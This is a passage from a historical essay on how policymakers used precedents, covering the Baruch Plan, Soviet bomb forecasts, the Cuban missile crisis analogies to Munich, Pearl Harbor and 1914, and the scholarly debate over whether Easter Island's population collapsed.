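The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich makes a broader objection in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She points out that most later nuclear crises were disagreements about where peaceful use ended, and that states had to negotiate that line. The consultants partly anticipated her, since they expected the line to move and wanted the authority to keep revising it. But they treated the revision mainly as a technical job, and a government told that its power station had become dangerous would hardly see it that way.

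### Punishment without a veto

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The plan Baruch presented on 14 June 1946 kept the idea of an international authority and added penalties. Offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants would have brought "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no country could have used its veto to escape it.

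Baruch gave two arguments for this in his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reprints. The first was that the world could not wait for a long debate, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The second was that "simple renunciation", without guarantees of security, had failed before. He probably had in mind the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which Germany, Italy and Japan had all renounced war. Baruch, who had advised President Wilson at the 1919 Paris peace conference that founded the League, now asked for "an international law with teeth in it".

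Interwar lessons explain Baruch's demand for punishment fairly well, but not the other changes he made. His plan gave mining and refining back to private industry, and it began with a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he wanted to protect American business, limit the risk if Moscow cheated, and avoid looking like a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. They describe the order of steps as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have stopped partway while losing little.

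The dispute over the veto was largely irrelevant. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be war, and the other powers could go to war whether or not the violator had a veto at the United Nations. Baruch had concluded from the League of Nations' failure that rules need enforcement. But the League's members had failed to stop Japan and Italy mainly because they were unwilling to fight, and a different voting rule would not have changed that.

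### From Gromyko's reply to the December vote

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing bombs within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Like the Geneva Protocol, the plan relied mostly on promises. That made it closer to the Protocol than the Acheson-Lilienthal report was, although an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory compares the report's approach to enforcement with the Protocol. The Americans would have had to give up their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

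Neither side moved much after that. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, sounded conciliatory when he arrived in New York, but then attacked the plan and Baruch personally. At the end of December the commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal, because nothing could take effect without Soviet consent.

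Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the negotiations "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The American and Soviet governments wanted incompatible things in Europe and had distrusted each other since early 1945. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 turned the American public against sharing anything. They judge that by the middle of that year both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

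Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the view that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The plan's order of steps gives that view some support, but Soviet documents suggest that a fairer plan might have failed too. UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible, or even desirable. Stalin wanted his own bomb, and he seems unlikely to have let foreign managers run Soviet mines.

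If the failure had that many causes, it is weak evidence about international control in general. It shows that the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the outcome.

### Threatening war while the monopoly lasted

Some people wanted to use the American monopoly before it ended. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that the country needed either an enforceable world agreement or exclusive supremacy for itself and its dependable allies. He also wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unreliable country's capacity to make atomic weapons. In October 1948 Churchill argued that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it made its demands before the Russians had the bomb.

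The philosopher Bertrand Russell also made this case, although in 1936 he had been a pacifist who opposed fighting Hitler, partly because he expected bombers to destroy civilisation. After the war he wrote that he had been mistaken, because appeasement encourages ever larger demands until one becomes intolerable. In December 1947 he proposed that a Western alliance invite the Soviet Union to join it on terms that included control of atomic weapons, and threaten war if the Soviets refused. He thought Stalin would probably give way. He later denied having supported such a policy, then admitted in a 1959 television interview that he had, and said that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

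Russell invoked appeasement directly. Groves's argument didn't depend on it, since he objected to any unreliable country having the bomb, whatever its aims. Churchill argued, as in his case for fighting in 1938, that an immediate confrontation would do less harm than a later one.

The resemblance to 1938 is weaker than it looks. Hitler had set a date for invading Czechoslovakia, and firmness meant resisting that attack. Stalin had imposed communist governments on much of eastern Europe, but he had no known plan to attack the West, and an ultimatum would have threatened to bomb his country unless he opened it to foreign control. Someone could accept the lesson of Munich and still regard the ultimatum as a different policy.

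For much of the period, the United States also lacked the means to wage preventive war. An American war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve, to attack 17 Soviet cities. At the end of that year the country had about seven. Secrecy was so tight that the planners didn't know this, and Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. The Soviet army could probably have responded to an attack by overrunning much of western Europe. Public opinion was another obstacle, though an inconsistent one. Zaidi and Dafoe write that preventive war was unpopular, but they also report a 1947 poll in which most people were willing to start an atomic war.

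### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

The case for an ultimatum, like Baruch's reluctance to compromise, depended on how long the American monopoly would last, and estimates of that differed by more than fifteen years.

| Forecast | Made in | First Soviet bomb, or loss of the monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy | September 1944 | Others could catch up within four years |
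| Franck and his colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the American lead |
| Groves | From November 1945 | Usually twenty years |
| Barnard and colleagues | March 1946 | Profound change within five to twenty years |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| Actual test | | 29 August 1949 |

The scientists were nearly right. They were, in effect, reasoning from the only precedent available, the Manhattan Project, which had taken less than four years. Groves saw how hard the same project had been and doubted that a poorer country wrecked by war could repeat it. He also believed that the United States and its allies had bought up nearly all the world's good uranium.

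Both of his reasons were weak. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a calculation that Soviet national output in 1946 was about fourteen times the total cost of the Manhattan Project, so Stalin could afford a similar project if he gave it priority. Soviet miners also found enough uranium in central Asia, eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia. Spies helped, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. But the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without them, and the Americans had already revealed the most useful fact, which was that such a bomb works.

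Groves's forecast lasted because hardly anyone could check it. He treated the uranium purchases as a state secret, and the secrecy rules also kept Bush, Conant and others who disagreed from arguing their case. The public was just as wrong in the other direction. In October 1947 about 60% of people in one survey thought Russia was already making atomic bombs in quantity. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA was still repeating its estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the explosion three days later.

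### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

Baruch told the commission that the terror of a weapon had never stopped anyone from using it. The recent history of poison gas already counted against that claim, and the later history of the bomb counts against it more strongly. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945, although within twenty years of Hiroshima Britain, France and China had joined the nuclear powers and the two largest arsenals had grown into the tens of thousands. The United States did not use one when it fought to a stalemate in Korea or lost in Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union when it failed in Afghanistan.

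None of the four precedents led people to expect this. Bombing suggested that governments would use whatever they had, and the 1930s suggested that a dictator with the bomb would use it or extort concessions with it. Gas came closest, but armies had masks against it and had often found it of limited use, whereas the atomic bomb had just destroyed two cities.

Brodie's idea of deterrence partly explains why no country has used the bomb in war since 1945. Washington and Moscow had strong reasons not to attack each other once both could retaliate. Deterrence explains less about Korea or Vietnam, where the enemy had no bomb, although American leaders did have to consider what the Soviet Union might do. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo also developed, which made using the bomb seem shameful as well as dangerous. American officials who considered using it in Korea also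 found practical objections, such as a shortage of suitable targets, so it is difficult to measure how much the taboo contributed to their restraint.

Others think the world has been lucky. The length of the record cannot settle the matter by itself. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% in every year since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without any would be

0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44.

If the annual risk of nuclear war had been 2%, the chance of avoiding one until now would have been about 19%. At 4% a year, it would have been about 4%. The record therefore makes a high constant risk unlikely, but it is consistent with a risk of 1% a year, and a policy with that risk would more likely than not have failed by now. A record of past extinctions would be blank because only survivors can write one, but that alone doesn't explain the absence of nuclear wars, since people would have survived many smaller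 ones and recorded them.

The dispute is therefore about how to interpret the near misses, of which the Cuban crisis of 1962 is the most famous. People who credit policy can say that in each case some safeguard or person stopped the escalation, as a sound system should. But sometimes a great deal depended on one person's judgement. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right, but he said years later that he had put the odds at about fifty-fifty.

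## The Cuban missile crisis: Munich against 1914

President John F. Kennedy had about a week, rather than Petrov's few minutes, to decide how to respond after an American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba in October 1962. He heard about them on the morning of 16 October and kept the discovery secret until the evening of 22 October, while a group of advisers, the ExComm, argued over what to do. Kennedy secretly taped many of their meetings, and *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) contains transcripts. The tapes show which precedents officials used in private.

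On the first day almost everyone, including Kennedy, expected to bomb the missiles. By 20 October he had chosen a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine".

### LeMay's Munich and Kennedy's

On 19 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, urged Kennedy to bomb military targets in Cuba without warning. Curtis LeMay, the air force chief, said a blockade would lead straight to war and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". The remark was also a dig at Kennedy personally, because his father had suffered political disgrace for supporting appeasement in the 1930s (Tierney, *Pearl Harbor in Reverse*, 2007).

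LeMay's argument resembled Churchill's case for fighting in 1938. LeMay thought the Soviet Union would use the delay from a blockade to hide its missiles and prepare them for firing, and that the United States would then drift into the same war on worse terms. But Chamberlain had given Hitler the Sudetenland, whereas a blockade gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, nothing.

When Kennedy asked about Soviet reprisals, LeMay said he expected none. Kennedy later objected that an air strike on Cuba would kill a lot of Russians and that the Soviet government would have to respond. LeMay disagreed, citing the precedent of Lebanon, where American marines had landed in 1958 and Moscow had backed off. But the marines had met no Soviet soldiers there.

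That morning Kennedy himself compared the crisis to the autumn of 1956, when the Soviet army crushed an uprising in Hungary while Britain and France were attacking Egypt. He feared that an attack on Cuba would give Khrushchev a similar opening to seize West Berlin, leaving the United States no response except nuclear weapons. The comparison favoured a limited response, but it left out the Western troops in Berlin. The Soviet army would have had to fight Americans to take West Berlin, which it had not had to do to retake Budapest.

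Kennedy accepted much of the Munich lesson. At 23 he had published *Why England Slept* (1940), in which he blamed Britain's weakness at Munich less on Chamberlain than on a country that had been slow to rearm. On 22 October he announced the blockade that LeMay had compared to Munich. In that speech, which Times Higher Education's *Cold war crisis in Camelot* (1998) quotes, he said that "the 1930s taught us a clear lesson", that unchecked aggression leads to war. Both men concluded from the 1930s that the United States had to act, but they could not learn from that decade how much force to use.

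Kennedy also had a reason to act that didn't depend on history. Bernstein (2012), in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, quotes him on 16 October wishing he had said the month before that he didn't care about missiles in Cuba. He had instead said the United States would not allow them, and he thought doing nothing now would increase the risks. He was less sure the missiles mattered militarily. The army chief, Earle Wheeler, thought they greatly increased the damage the Soviet Union could do. But David Shoup, the head of the Marines, pointed out that the Soviet Union had long had more missiles aimed at America from its own territory, and nobody had attacked it for that. Kennedy agreed that the Cuban missiles added to the danger but did not create it.

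### Pearl Harbor in reverse

Pearl Harbor, the naval base in Hawaii that Japan attacked without warning on 7 December 1941, was the precedent that most clearly changed minds. On 16 October Marshall Carter, the deputy director of the CIA, cited it when he warned that a surprise attack on Cuba would only be the beginning. The next day the CIA's director, John McCone, made a moral argument from it, saying the country would have to live with a "Pearl Harbor indictment". On 18 October George Ball, who later argued against treating Korea as a precedent for Vietnam, told the ExComm that a strike without warning was the kind of thing one might expect from the Soviet Union.

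Tierney, who listened to the tapes, considers Ball's remark a turning point. Kennedy had been objecting to a warning, but afterwards he favoured one. When General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, suggested attacking on a Sunday, Kennedy replied that "Sunday has historic disadvantages". His brother Robert, the attorney general, changed his position even more. Two days earlier he had wanted to invade and had wondered aloud about sinking the *Maine* again as a pretext, referring to the American warship whose loss helped start a war with Spain in 1898. Now he said that attacking a small country without warning would be "a hell of a burden to carry".

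Giving up surprise made every kind of air strike less attractive. A warning would let the Cubans prepare their air defences, so the United States would need a much larger attack and would still be less likely to destroy all the missiles. A larger attack would also make Soviet retaliation more likely. This was one reason the blockade gained support.

The Pearl Harbor comparison left out the provocation. Dean Acheson, by then a former secretary of state, called it "silly". He argued that Japan had attacked without provocation a fleet thousands of miles from Japan, whereas the Soviet Union had secretly put missiles ninety miles from Florida while denying it. Tierney thinks Acheson had a point, because the likeness was largely a surface similarity, with aircraft coming in from the sea. Kennedy had shown few scruples about surprise attacks in April 1961, when he backed a landing by Cuban exiles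 at the Bay of Pigs, but that landing did not look like Pearl Harbor.

Tierney also concludes that the analogy alone would have been enough to rule out a surprise attack. That is hard to establish, because Kennedy always had other reasons too. In the same discussion on 18 October, the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said the United States could probably keep track of the missiles after a warning, which weakened one of Kennedy's main objections. Four days later Kennedy told members of Congress that a surprise strike would have been another Pearl Harbor and would have destroyed only half the missiles. Nobody knows what he would have done if the air force had been able to promise to destroy all of them.

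### 1914 as Barbara Tuchman told it

*The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the first month of World War I, came out in February 1962, and McNamara gave Kennedy a copy. Humanities' *The Dramatist* (2012) describes the book as showing how military timetables forced Germany, Britain and France into war while their leaders tried to pull back. Library of America's *How Barbara Tuchman’s The Guns of August influenced decision making* (2012) reprints Taylor's recollection that Kennedy often quoted it. Kennedy took it as evidence that generals tend to have only one solution, leaving political leaders to choose between an inflexible war plan and doing nothing.

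This reading, a version of the spiral model, favoured the blockade. Kennedy could tighten a blockade, relax it or follow it with an air strike, and Soviet ships could turn back before anyone died. The reading also fitted the advice he was getting. LeMay told him it made no sense to bomb the missiles without also bombing Cuba's aircraft, radar and communications, and Wheeler wanted an air strike, a blockade and an invasion.

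However, Tuchman had deliberately left out Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia and Russia, and she covered the assassination of the Austrian archduke and the ultimatums that followed in one paragraph. Her readers therefore learned much more about how the war spread than about whether any government had wanted it. Danforth (2015) notes in *Can History Save the World?* that many historians think Germany did. If they are right, 1914 could equally support firmness. Another objection, from a contributor to a debate on H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, is that when both sides regard war as disastrous, the danger of stumbling into one may be the only thing that makes them compromise, so a leader who removes that danger too early may lose the chance of a settlement.

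### What the advisers did not know

Kennedy's advisers compared precedents without knowing what the Soviet Union had already put in Cuba. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022) lists Soviet troops, tactical nuclear weapons and nuclear torpedoes among the things American intelligence missed. Tactical weapons are short-range weapons meant for battle, for example against a landing force.

| | American estimate, October 1962 | Later figure |
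|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops in Cuba | About 10,000 | About 42,000 |
| Warheads for the medium-range missiles | None located | 36 |
| Tactical nuclear warheads | None located | Nearly 100 |
| Nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines nearby | Unknown | 4 |

The count of 36 comes from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Americans learned of the tactical warheads only in January 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, who had planned the Soviet operation, revealed them at a conference in Havana.

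These gaps matter most for the advice to invade. Wheeler told Kennedy that a surprise air strike, a blockade and an invasion together carried the lowest risk, because only troops on the ground could ensure that the missiles were eliminated. Pentagon papers that the National Security Archive (2012) published estimated 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days, even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. Intelligence officers had spotted at least one Luna, a rocket launcher that could fire nuclear warheads. On 2 November Taylor still called the invasion plans "adequate and feasible", provided that no battlefield nuclear weapons were used.

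Cuba held nuclear warheads for the Lunas and about 80 more for cruise missiles. On 19 October the navy chief, George Anderson, had described the short-range cruise missiles in Cuba as primarily for coastal defence. An invasion force would have met four times as many Soviet troops as it expected, and those troops could have destroyed its beachheads with nuclear weapons. Wheeler's reasoning was sensible given the figures he had, but given the later figures, he was recommending perhaps the most dangerous option.

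Soviet officers might not have used the warheads. During the crisis Moscow ordered its commander in Cuba not to fire any without permission, and the officer in charge of the nuclear forces there later wrote that "only madmen could unleash a war" with tactical weapons (National Security Archive, 2022). But the warheads apparently had no locks that only Moscow could open. LeMay had considered only whether Khrushchev would dare to retaliate, but American safety would have depended on officers obeying orders while under bombardment and possibly out of contact with their government.

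The blockade was also more dangerous than Kennedy's advisers realised. On 27 October American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire the torpedo. The blockade was still a better choice than invasion for a government that knew so little, because Kennedy could call it off.

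### The secret trade

On 26 October Khrushchev wrote privately to Kennedy, offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and promised that the Jupiters would go within months if Moscow kept the promise secret. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles, and the Jupiters left Turkey the following April.

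Only nine American officials knew of the trade at the time, according to the Wilson Center. Kennedy began hiding it within hours. History News Network recounts that he telephoned three former presidents and misled them all, telling Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal".

During the ExComm's discussions, Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, suggested giving up the missiles in Turkey. He also wanted to abandon the American base at Guantánamo. In December 1962 the journalists Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett quoted an unnamed official in the Saturday Evening Post as saying, "Adlai wanted a Munich." Time's *Bobby's View* (1968), a report on Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days*, still said Stevenson had advocated "appeasement". President Kennedy never conceded Guantánamo, but he did concede the missiles in Turkey, so on that point Stevenson's critics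 were using Munich to condemn a concession the president had made himself.

Kennedy's former aides kept protecting the secret. In 1982 six of them, including McNamara and Bundy, acknowledged the private assurance in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* but denied that it was a "deal". In 1989 Dobrynin asked in public why the Americans had never admitted the trade, and Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, confessed that he had cut it from *Thirteen Days* when he edited the book. According to the historian Philip Nash's account, quoted by Awesome Stories, Sorensen said that Robert Kennedy's notes had been "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal.

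Early histories therefore showed a heroic president forcing the Soviets to back down, an image that Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, says survives in the public mind. In this version, Khrushchev gave way to threats and received only a vague promise about Cuba, so the crisis seemed to prove the Munich lesson that aggressors retreat when a leader stands firm. In October 2002 President George W. Bush quoted Kennedy's speech of 22 October 1962 when he made the case for confronting Iraq.

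The concealment's effect on later decisions is harder to judge. Lyndon Johnson, then vice-president, was not one of the nine, and within three years he was deciding whether to fight in Vietnam. But Bundy, McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, all knew about the trade and still advised him to send troops.

The full record doesn't show that the concession alone ended the crisis either. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that Khrushchev had decided to withdraw the missiles before he heard, on 28 October, of Robert Kennedy's promise. He knew that American forces were preparing to attack, and the United States had offered a pledge not to invade. The trade made retreat easier for him, but nobody can say whether he would have kept to his decision without it.

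### Did the memory of 1914 keep the peace?

According to *Thirteen Days*, Kennedy told his brother Robert that he would not follow a course that let anyone write a book like Tuchman's about the crisis and call it *The Missiles of October*. The memoir places this on "Saturday night, October 26", although that Saturday was the 27th. On either date, Kennedy had chosen the blockade about a week earlier, so the remark is poor evidence of why he chose it. The memoir is also unreliable, because it portrays Robert Kennedy as an opponent of air strikes from the first day, but the tapes show him calling for an invasion.

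Taylor is a better witness to Tuchman's influence, because he had supported the air strike and had less reason to make Kennedy's reading look wise. But in the recording of 19 October Kennedy calls Egypt and Hungary "the obvious parallels" and doesn't mention 1914. He explains the blockade as a way to avoid escalation to nuclear war.

Kennedy had reason to fear that even without reading history. The United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000, by Bernstein's count, and he told the Chiefs that an attack on American cities could cause 80 to 100 million casualties. Kim and Martín (2021), in *At the Brink of Nuclear War*, connect American choices in the crisis to whether retaliation was feasible against an opponent that could strike back. Robert Kennedy gave a similar warning, according to Dobrynin's report of their meeting, which is quoted in Awesome Stories'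 *The Secret Deal*. The attorney general said that if the United States bombed Cuba, the Soviet Union would respond in Europe, and millions of Americans and Russians would die. He cited no precedent in the quoted passages.

Fear of nuclear war doesn't fully explain the blockade, because LeMay also knew the dangers and thought delay would make them worse. Kennedy, unlike LeMay, believed that two governments could blunder into a war neither wanted, and 1914 is the standard example. But he believed this before he read Tuchman, whose book probably gave him a vivid example of it. At the Vienna summit in June 1961, eight months before the book appeared, he had annoyed Khrushchev by repeatedly warning about miscalculation.

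The example may have had more effect in the last days of the crisis. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba, killing its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed in advance to bomb the missile site if this happened, but he held back, refusing the kind of automatic military response that Tuchman had described. He gave a simpler reason for trading away the missiles in Turkey, telling the ExComm that any rational man would think it "a very fair trade".

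Chamberlain had also been trying not to repeat 1914, as Danforth points out, but Hitler, unlike Khrushchev, wanted war. Schlesinger (1999), in *Foreword*, quotes Kennedy as saying in the spring of 1963 that Khrushchev wanted to prevent a nuclear war but had hard-liners who saw every step towards that as appeasement. Kennedy said he had similar problems. Kennedy's evidence about Khrushchev, which he could not have found in a book about 1914, came from their letters and from what Khrushchev had done in the crisis.

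## Easter Island and the ozone layer: environmental precedents

An environmental precedent should be easier to check than a diplomatic one, because its lesson depends on physical causes that leave traces in soil, bones and air, rather than on intentions like Khrushchev's, which Kennedy had to work out. Easter Island is the standard example of a society that ruined itself, and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that saved the ozone layer, is the standard example of averting an environmental disaster. The evidence supports the ozone account much better than the Easter Island one, although the diplomats who copied the treaty may have copied the wrong parts.

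### Diamond's warning

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, lies in the Pacific about 3,700 kilometres west of South America. Its Polynesian settlers carved hundreds of giant stone statues, but the Dutch sailors who arrived in 1722 found a nearly treeless island with perhaps 3,000 people. In *Easter's End* (1995), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that the islanders had wiped out their forest and that their society had then fallen into chaos and cannibalism. He expanded the account in his book *Collapse* (2005). In his account, the islanders could not build fishing canoes without palms, and erosion ruined their fields. Time's review of the book, *When Things Fall Apart*, quotes his list of what came next: "starvation, a population crash, and a descent into cannibalism".

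Diamond meant this as a warning to everyone. At the end of his 1995 essay, which the blog post *Time to start making huge stone heads* (2009) reprints, he called the island "Earth writ small". He likened the islanders to humanity and the ocean to space, with neither population able to leave. He predicted that on its present course the world would exhaust its major fisheries, its rainforests, its fossil fuels and much of its soil by the time his sons reached the age he was then, in the 2040s.

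Diamond also found some hope in the comparison. In *Cocooned by privilege but driving on the edge*, he wrote that the islanders had no way of knowing what deforestation would do, whereas people today can learn from distant places and from the past. Learning from them requires an accurate account of what happened.

### The argument in two equations

In *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, the economists Brander and Taylor (1998) turned the story into a testable model. It tracks the stock of forest and soil (S) and the number of people (L).

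dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − αβLS

dL/dt = L(b − d + φαβS)

The first equation gives the change in the stock. Its first term is logistic regrowth, which is slow when little forest is left to reproduce, fastest at half the maximum, and zero when the stock reaches K, the most the island can hold. The second term is the harvest, which rises with the number of people and with the stock, because a fuller forest is easier to exploit. The harvest also depends on the harvesters' productivity (α) and the share of labour that goes into harvesting (β).

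The second equation gives the change in population. Without a harvest, deaths would exceed births, so b − d is negative. Each person's harvest is αβS, and φ measures how strongly that harvest raises births or lowers deaths. People in this model don't gain by leaving a tree for later because nobody owns the forest.

Brander and Taylor measured time in decades and used these values:

| Quantity | Value | Reason |
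|---|---|---|
| K | 12,000 units | A scale similar to the size of the population |
| r | 0.04 | The island's palm grew very slowly |
| α | 0.00001 | With a full stock, a household could support itself with about 20% of its labour |
| β | 0.4 | Harvesting probably took a little under half of all labour |
| b − d | −0.1 | Without the stock, the population would shrink by 10% a decade |
| φ | 4 | The population grows while the stock is above roughly half its maximum |
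| First settlers | 40 | A common estimate |

When 40 settlers land on an untouched island, the population grows by

−0.1 + (4 × 0.00001 × 0.4 × 12,000) = 0.092,

or 9.2% a decade. It goes on growing until the stock falls to 6,250 units, where births and deaths balance. By then, about 900 years after the landing, there are about 10,000 people. They harvest 250 units a decade, but only about 120 units grow back. The stock therefore keeps shrinking and the population falls with it. In the long run these equations allow about 4,800 people, less than half the peak.

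Brander and Taylor started the model around AD 400, the date archaeologists then gave for people's arrival on the island. The model's population was 3,800 in 1722, compared with an estimate of 3,000, and 3,400 in 1774, compared with an estimate of 2,000 from Captain Cook's visit.

The model can also explain why other Polynesian islands did not collapse. Easter Island's palm took 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, while the common palms elsewhere took seven to ten. When Brander and Taylor raised the resource's growth rate, r, from 0.04 to 0.35 and changed nothing else, the population peaked at 42,245 and settled at 41,927, a drop too small for archaeologists to detect. When the resource's carrying capacity, K, was small enough, the population died out, which might explain why 12 Polynesian islands that people had once settled were empty when Europeans found them.

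This argument is much better than a bare comparison because it identifies the causes that have to carry over. A society is at risk if its resource regrows slowly, anyone may take from it, and people have more surviving children when they consume more. The last condition does not hold in rich countries today, where birth rates fall as incomes rise. The model also leaves out technical progress, which Brander and Taylor called a serious omission for the modern world. *Economics and the Easter Island Metaphor*, by Dalton, Coats and Taylor, describes economists' later attempts to add conflict, customs and technology. So even if Diamond was right about the island, it was a model for particular fisheries and forests rather than for the Earth.

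### Did the population crash?

Almost all researchers agree that Easter Island lost its forest after people arrived, but they disagree about what destroyed the forest and whether the population collapsed as a result.

The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo concluded in 2006 that people had arrived on Easter Island only around 1200. They had dug at Anakena, a beach where the first canoes probably landed, and discarded unreliable radiocarbon dates from earlier work. Later research broadly supports their date. *Megalithic statue (moai) production on Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Chile)*, a November 2025 study of the statue quarry, puts settlement in the thirteenth century and describes dispersed communities along the coast.

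The later settlement date greatly weakens the model. Anderies and Bozicevic, of Arizona State University, have published code for it, so anyone can rerun the equations with a landing in 1250. With the other values unchanged, the model produces a population of roughly 2,500 in 1722, the year the Dutch arrived, and that population is still growing. This is close to the usual estimate for that year, but the model reaches it without a crash. The original match therefore depended on an early settlement date that archaeologists have since abandoned.

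Hunt also blamed rats, which came with the settlers and ate the palms' seeds. Salon's *Are we not rats?* (2006) summarises his case as rats destroying the forest and Western contact destroying the people. Other evidence for a large, warlike population has weakened too. Brander and Taylor thought 3,000 people were too few to move the larger statues without timber, but Hunt and Lipo later had 18 people use ropes to rock an upright replica of more than four tonnes forward. The experiment doesn't show how islanders moved statues of up to 80 tonnes. Brander and Taylor also called the island's obsidian blades "almost certainly" weapons. Lipo and colleagues measured more than 400 blades in 2016 and concluded that most were poorly shaped for stabbing and were probably general-purpose tools.

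In 2011 Diamond replied that essentially all other archaeologists working on the island considered Hunt and Lipo's conclusions "transparently wrong", according to RealKM's *Collapse of the Easter Island ecocide theory*. He rejected the theory about rats and pointed to evidence that people had felled the trees. Flenley, Butler and Bahn, in *Respect versus contempt for evidence*, accused Hunt and Lipo of ignoring testimony that didn't suit them, including that of Forster, who had sailed with Cook. SourceWatch's wiki page *Easter Island (parable) arguments* concludes that Hunt and Lipo misrepresented research on nuts that rats had gnawed, and that Diamond read too much into a pilot dig. Both criticisms concern the loss of the trees, and even if Diamond is right about that, he could still be wrong about a crash.

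Two studies from 2024 tested whether the island's population had crashed. In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), including Hunt and Lipo, looked for rock gardens, plots where islanders spread stones to keep the soil moist and add nutrients. They trained a computer program on gardens that archaeologists had identified on the ground, then ran it on short-wave infrared satellite images, which show differences in soil moisture and minerals. The program classified land correctly about 82% of the time, compared with about 60% for an earlier survey. It found 0.76 square kilometres of gardens, while the earlier survey had found between 4.9 and 21.1. Davis and colleagues calculated that sweet potatoes from these gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people, compared with more than 16,000 in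 an earlier calculation.

However, the survey's population table lists the 0.76 square kilometres of gardens as 760 hectares, when it should be 76. At the same yields, 76 hectares would feed only about 390 people, far fewer than Europeans found. Unless the area is wrong, the islanders must have got most of their food elsewhere, and we can't estimate the population from the gardens. The survey still removes an argument for a population of 16,000, but it doesn't establish a maximum of 4,000. Modern farming and building have also disturbed about 25 square kilometres of the island and may have destroyed some gardens.

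The genetic evidence is stronger. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced DNA from 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. All were probably born before the 1860s but after the supposed crash of the 1600s, so a severe crash should have left a mark in their genomes. The researchers estimated how the population had changed from the way genetic variants occur together, then compared the real genomes with simulations of many crashes of different dates and sizes.

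In the collapse story, the population fell from about 15,000 to between 1,500 and 3,000, so 10–20% survived. Simulations in which 10–50% survived did not match the fifteen genomes, and the best match was a simulation with no crash. The population seems to have been smallest around settlement and to have grown steadily until the 1860s. The number of inhabitants can't be worked out from fifteen genomes, and the test could have missed a loss of less than half. In Brander and Taylor's model, the population falls from 10,000 to 3,800. That 38% survival rate is within the range that failed to match, although the model's decline takes centuries and the simulated crashes were sudden.

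The crash that historians can document began later, when slave raiders from Peru took about a third of the island's roughly 3,000 people in 1862 and 1863. A few captives came back with smallpox, and by 1877 only 111 people remained. *Easter Island genocide or ecocide* (2005), a post on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, points out that visitors wrote down most of the islanders' oral traditions after these disasters, and says there is no archaeological evidence of starvation or cannibalism. If so, Diamond may have used the memories of survivors of the 1860s as evidence about the 1600s.

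The 2009 book *Questioning Collapse* argued that societies like Easter Island's had mostly endured. Diamond reviewed it in Nature, and Cambridge University Press' *From the Editors of Questioning Collapse* (2010) complained that he had not told readers it criticised his own book. According to Savage Minds' *Questioning Collapse* (2010), Diamond objected to calling a society "heart-warmingly resilient" when everyone in it ended up dead. That is fair of the Norse settlers of Greenland, another of his cases, but the Easter Islanders' descendants still live on the island.

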